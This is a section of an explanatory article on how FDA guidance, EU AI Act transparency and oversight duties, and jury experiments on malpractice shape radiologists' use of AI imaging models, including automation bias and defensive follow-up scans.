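According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from 29 January, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary with a recommended diagnosis, which the radiologist then revises. If the same program also extracts the findings from the image, the FDA regulates it as a device. Models such as NV-Reason-CT also extract findings from images, since they write reports directly from scans.

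To help clinicians review a program's output independently, the FDA guidance also recommends that manufacturers identify the program's inputs and describe its data well enough for clinicians to judge whether their own patients resemble those in the data. Manufacturers should also report test results and identify any patient groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA adds that urgency makes automation bias worse.

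One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads mammography reports and other records and suggests follow-up. It was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its manufacturer has published a summary of its performance. The FDA would still regulate it as a device because clinicians can't tell which information it used from a patient's record, how the cases were distributed among the sites, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

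Most of the imaging models in the earlier sections would fail the same test. A chest radiologist can confirm that a circled spot is a nodule but can't review the model's basis for circling it. The neurosurgeons who saw a tumour grade and a heatmap couldn't review the model's basis for the grade either.

Because imaging software is outside the exemption, the condition about independent review doesn't apply to it. Instead, the manufacturer has to satisfy the FDA, usually through the 510(k) process. This arrangement is defensible because the FDA can demand test data, and a radiologist can't inspect how a deep network reached its output. But the FDA reviews a product before it reaches the market, so the radiologist still has to make the decision about each patient.

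### What a clearance record discloses

Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, publishes a copy of the FDA clearance record for Arterys MICA, a program for viewing and measuring medical images. The program's optional Cardio AI module analyses MRI scans of the heart and major vessels. According to the record, the module produces clinically relevant and reproducible measurements, and the manufacturer validated it on images from 1.5 and 3.0 tesla scanners, the two usual magnet strengths.

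A radiologist can learn from this description what the module is for and whether it suits the strength of her scanner. It omits the number of patients in the tests, their diseases, and the kinds of scan on which the measurements go wrong. If her patient was born with a single working heart chamber, she can't tell whether the developer trained or tested the module on anyone with such a heart, so she has to check its outlines of the chamber herself.

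Information about training can be just as limited. In its notes on the summary for an ultrasound tool, Innolitics points out that the manufacturer kept test images separate from training images but did not explain specifically how it had labelled the training images. This single example, from ultrasound rather than MRI or CT, shows only that such a gap can occur.

The product's labelling, which includes its instructions, may contain more information. Medical image analysers are programs that direct clinicians' attention to suspicious parts of an image. The federal rule for these programs, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the labelling to describe situations in which the device may fail, such as poor image quality or certain groups of patients. The labelling must also summarise the test results by relevant factors, such as lesion type and imaging equipment. A hospital should therefore ask for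 the full labelling before buying a product and make sure that radiologists can open it at their workstations.

### European duties from August 2028

The EU's AI Act sets out more explicit duties for developers. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to understand their output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply clear instructions that cover accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the training data and the system's performance in specific groups of people.

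Article 14 concerns human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

Neither article clearly requires a reason for each finding. A developer might try to comply with a heatmap, or with good instructions and detailed test results. The word "sufficient" in the transparency requirement leaves it unclear whether a heatmap has to show what the model actually relied on, although one that didn't could hardly help a radiologist interpret the output correctly.

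These duties will apply to AI medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original law provided. They cover devices that an outside body must assess under EU device law, including most diagnostic software. National Law Review reports that the amendment with the new date took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment's preamble, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

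Many products will be exempt from the duties for longer. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the rule that a system already on the market by the deadline has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A system counts as on the market once its first unit is sold, so if a developer sells one copy of a nodule model in July 2028, a hospital could buy the same unchanged model in 2031 without the protection of Articles 13 and 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but the rule doesn't mention public hospitals, so it is unclear how many of them will benefit.

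The duties could also change before they take effect. The amendment kept medical devices among the products to which the duties apply directly, although it removed machinery. But Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

The duty concerning automation bias may be the hardest to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for putting the burden mainly on developers and not adequately addressing how design and context cause the bias. Hospitals control much of that context, including how many scans a radiologist reads each day and whether she sees the model's marks before or after reading the scan herself.

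Automation bias is also difficult to prove in a particular decision. A radiologist who accepts a false mark may have given it too much weight, or she may have weighed it sensibly and been unlucky. The aneurysm study had the same reader's judgement of the scan without the marks, but a regulator who investigates one patient's misdiagnosis won't have that comparison.

### How jurors judge a missed finding

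In an American malpractice trial, the patient has to show that the doctor failed in a duty of care and that the failure caused harm. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how a model's output affects jurors' views of that duty.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. He had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or lung cancer in a patient who died after treatment was delayed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the story. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

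| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no model | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The model also missed the disease | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The same, and 1% of the model's clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The model flagged the disease | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The same, and 50% of the model's flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist looked worse when he overruled a correct flag than when he missed the disease without a model, by about 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13 for the cancer. It helped him little if the model had missed the disease too, since the small reductions in the second row could easily be due to chance.

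Learning the model's error rate made participants more lenient, but the effect was clear only for the brain bleed. Whether this leniency is justified is debatable. If half of a model's flags are correct, a flagged patient has an even chance of bleeding, which is a strong reason to examine the scan again. But participants who don't know the error rate may assume that the model is nearly always right and that only a careless radiologist would disagree with it.

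The 1 per cent figure can also make a model look better than it is. If ten of 1,000 scans show bleeding, a program that called every scan clear would be wrong about ten of them, which is the same 1 per cent. Jurors would need the model's sensitivity as well to judge how much its clear result should have reassured the radiologist.

The same group tested a possible remedy in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the model had flagged. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible injury. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the model's output already on the screen. In the other, he read it first without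 the output and then again with it.

About 75 per cent of participants sided with the patient after the single reading and 53 per cent after the double one. The second figure is close to the 56 per cent who sided with the patient in the first experiment when the radiologist had no model, although the participants were different people. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the participants were responding to how he had worked.

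Real juries hear lawyers and expert witnesses and discuss the case, while these participants read a short account and answered alone. The percentages are therefore not predictions of how often patients would win. The model's finding could make a larger difference to real verdicts. If 12 jurors with the views in the first table always followed their initial majority, the patient would win about 56 per cent of the brain bleed trials without a model and about 92 per cent of those where the model had flagged the bleed. Testimony and discussion could also make the difference smaller, for instance if an expert explained how often the model raises false alarms.

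Many disputes settle before trial, but expectations about juries influence settlements too. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who co-authored the second experiment, told Radiology Business that such results can help hospitals decide which AI products to buy, how doctors should work with them and whether to settle a case.

### Reasons to defer, overrule or order another scan

Juries see a biased sample of a radiologist's decisions. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the aneurysm software flagged 18 people with an aneurysm and 147 without one. If a radiologist dismisses 140 of the false flags and two of the correct ones, she spares 140 people an unnecessary follow-up, but only the two with a missed aneurysm have a reason to sue her for dismissing a flag.

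This helps explain why two readers in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up marks they doubted. Teaching them about automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, might not change that, because they would already think the model was probably wrong and would order a follow-up scan to protect themselves.

This fear can lead to extra scans. Suppose that missing an aneurysm harms a patient 50 times as much as an unnecessary follow-up scan does. Follow-up is worthwhile if the probability of an aneurysm is above 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. If fear of a lawsuit makes the radiologist treat a miss as 500 times as bad, she will order a scan at any probability above 0.2 per cent. She will then follow up a mark that has a 1 per cent chance of being right, even though the scan does the patient more harm than good on average. If she did this for 1,000 patients with such marks, about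 990 would have an unnecessary scan.

Accepting a doubtful flag can also bring legal risk if an unnecessary blood thinner or catheter angiogram harms the patient. Both jury experiments concerned missed disease, so they can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false flag. If jurors excused her because her reading matched the model's, she would have another reason to defer to the model. A follow-up MRI scan carries less risk than treatment or angiography, so it is the easiest choice for a radiologist who doubts a flag but is afraid to dismiss it.

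A hospital can reduce the pressure to defer by measuring and recording how often the model's flags are wrong on its own patients. In the brain bleed case, knowing that half of the flags were false removed the entire penalty for overruling the model. But this also implies that a radiologist who misses disease has a better excuse if the model raises many false flags than if it is accurate.

Reading the scan before seeing the model's output is a better defence, because it also helps protect the patient from automation bias. But a hospital could formally require two readings without giving radiologists enough time for either. Jurors who saw only the record might still be impressed.

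It also helps if the radiologist can write down why she overruled the model. For the man with a bright strip under his replaced skull bone, she could record that the strip was equally thick and bright on the scan from the day after his operation. Another radiologist could later check that reason on the same images, even if nobody learned why the model flagged the scan.

The doctor has no such evidence for the woman whose scan was clean but whose cancer risk Sybil estimated at 10 per cent. If he ignores the score and she develops cancer, her lawyer can present it as a warning he dismissed, and he can't point to anything on the scan that contradicted it. Neither jury experiment tested such a forecast, but the doctor has an obvious legal reason to order an extra scan at six months, even though few women like her would benefit.
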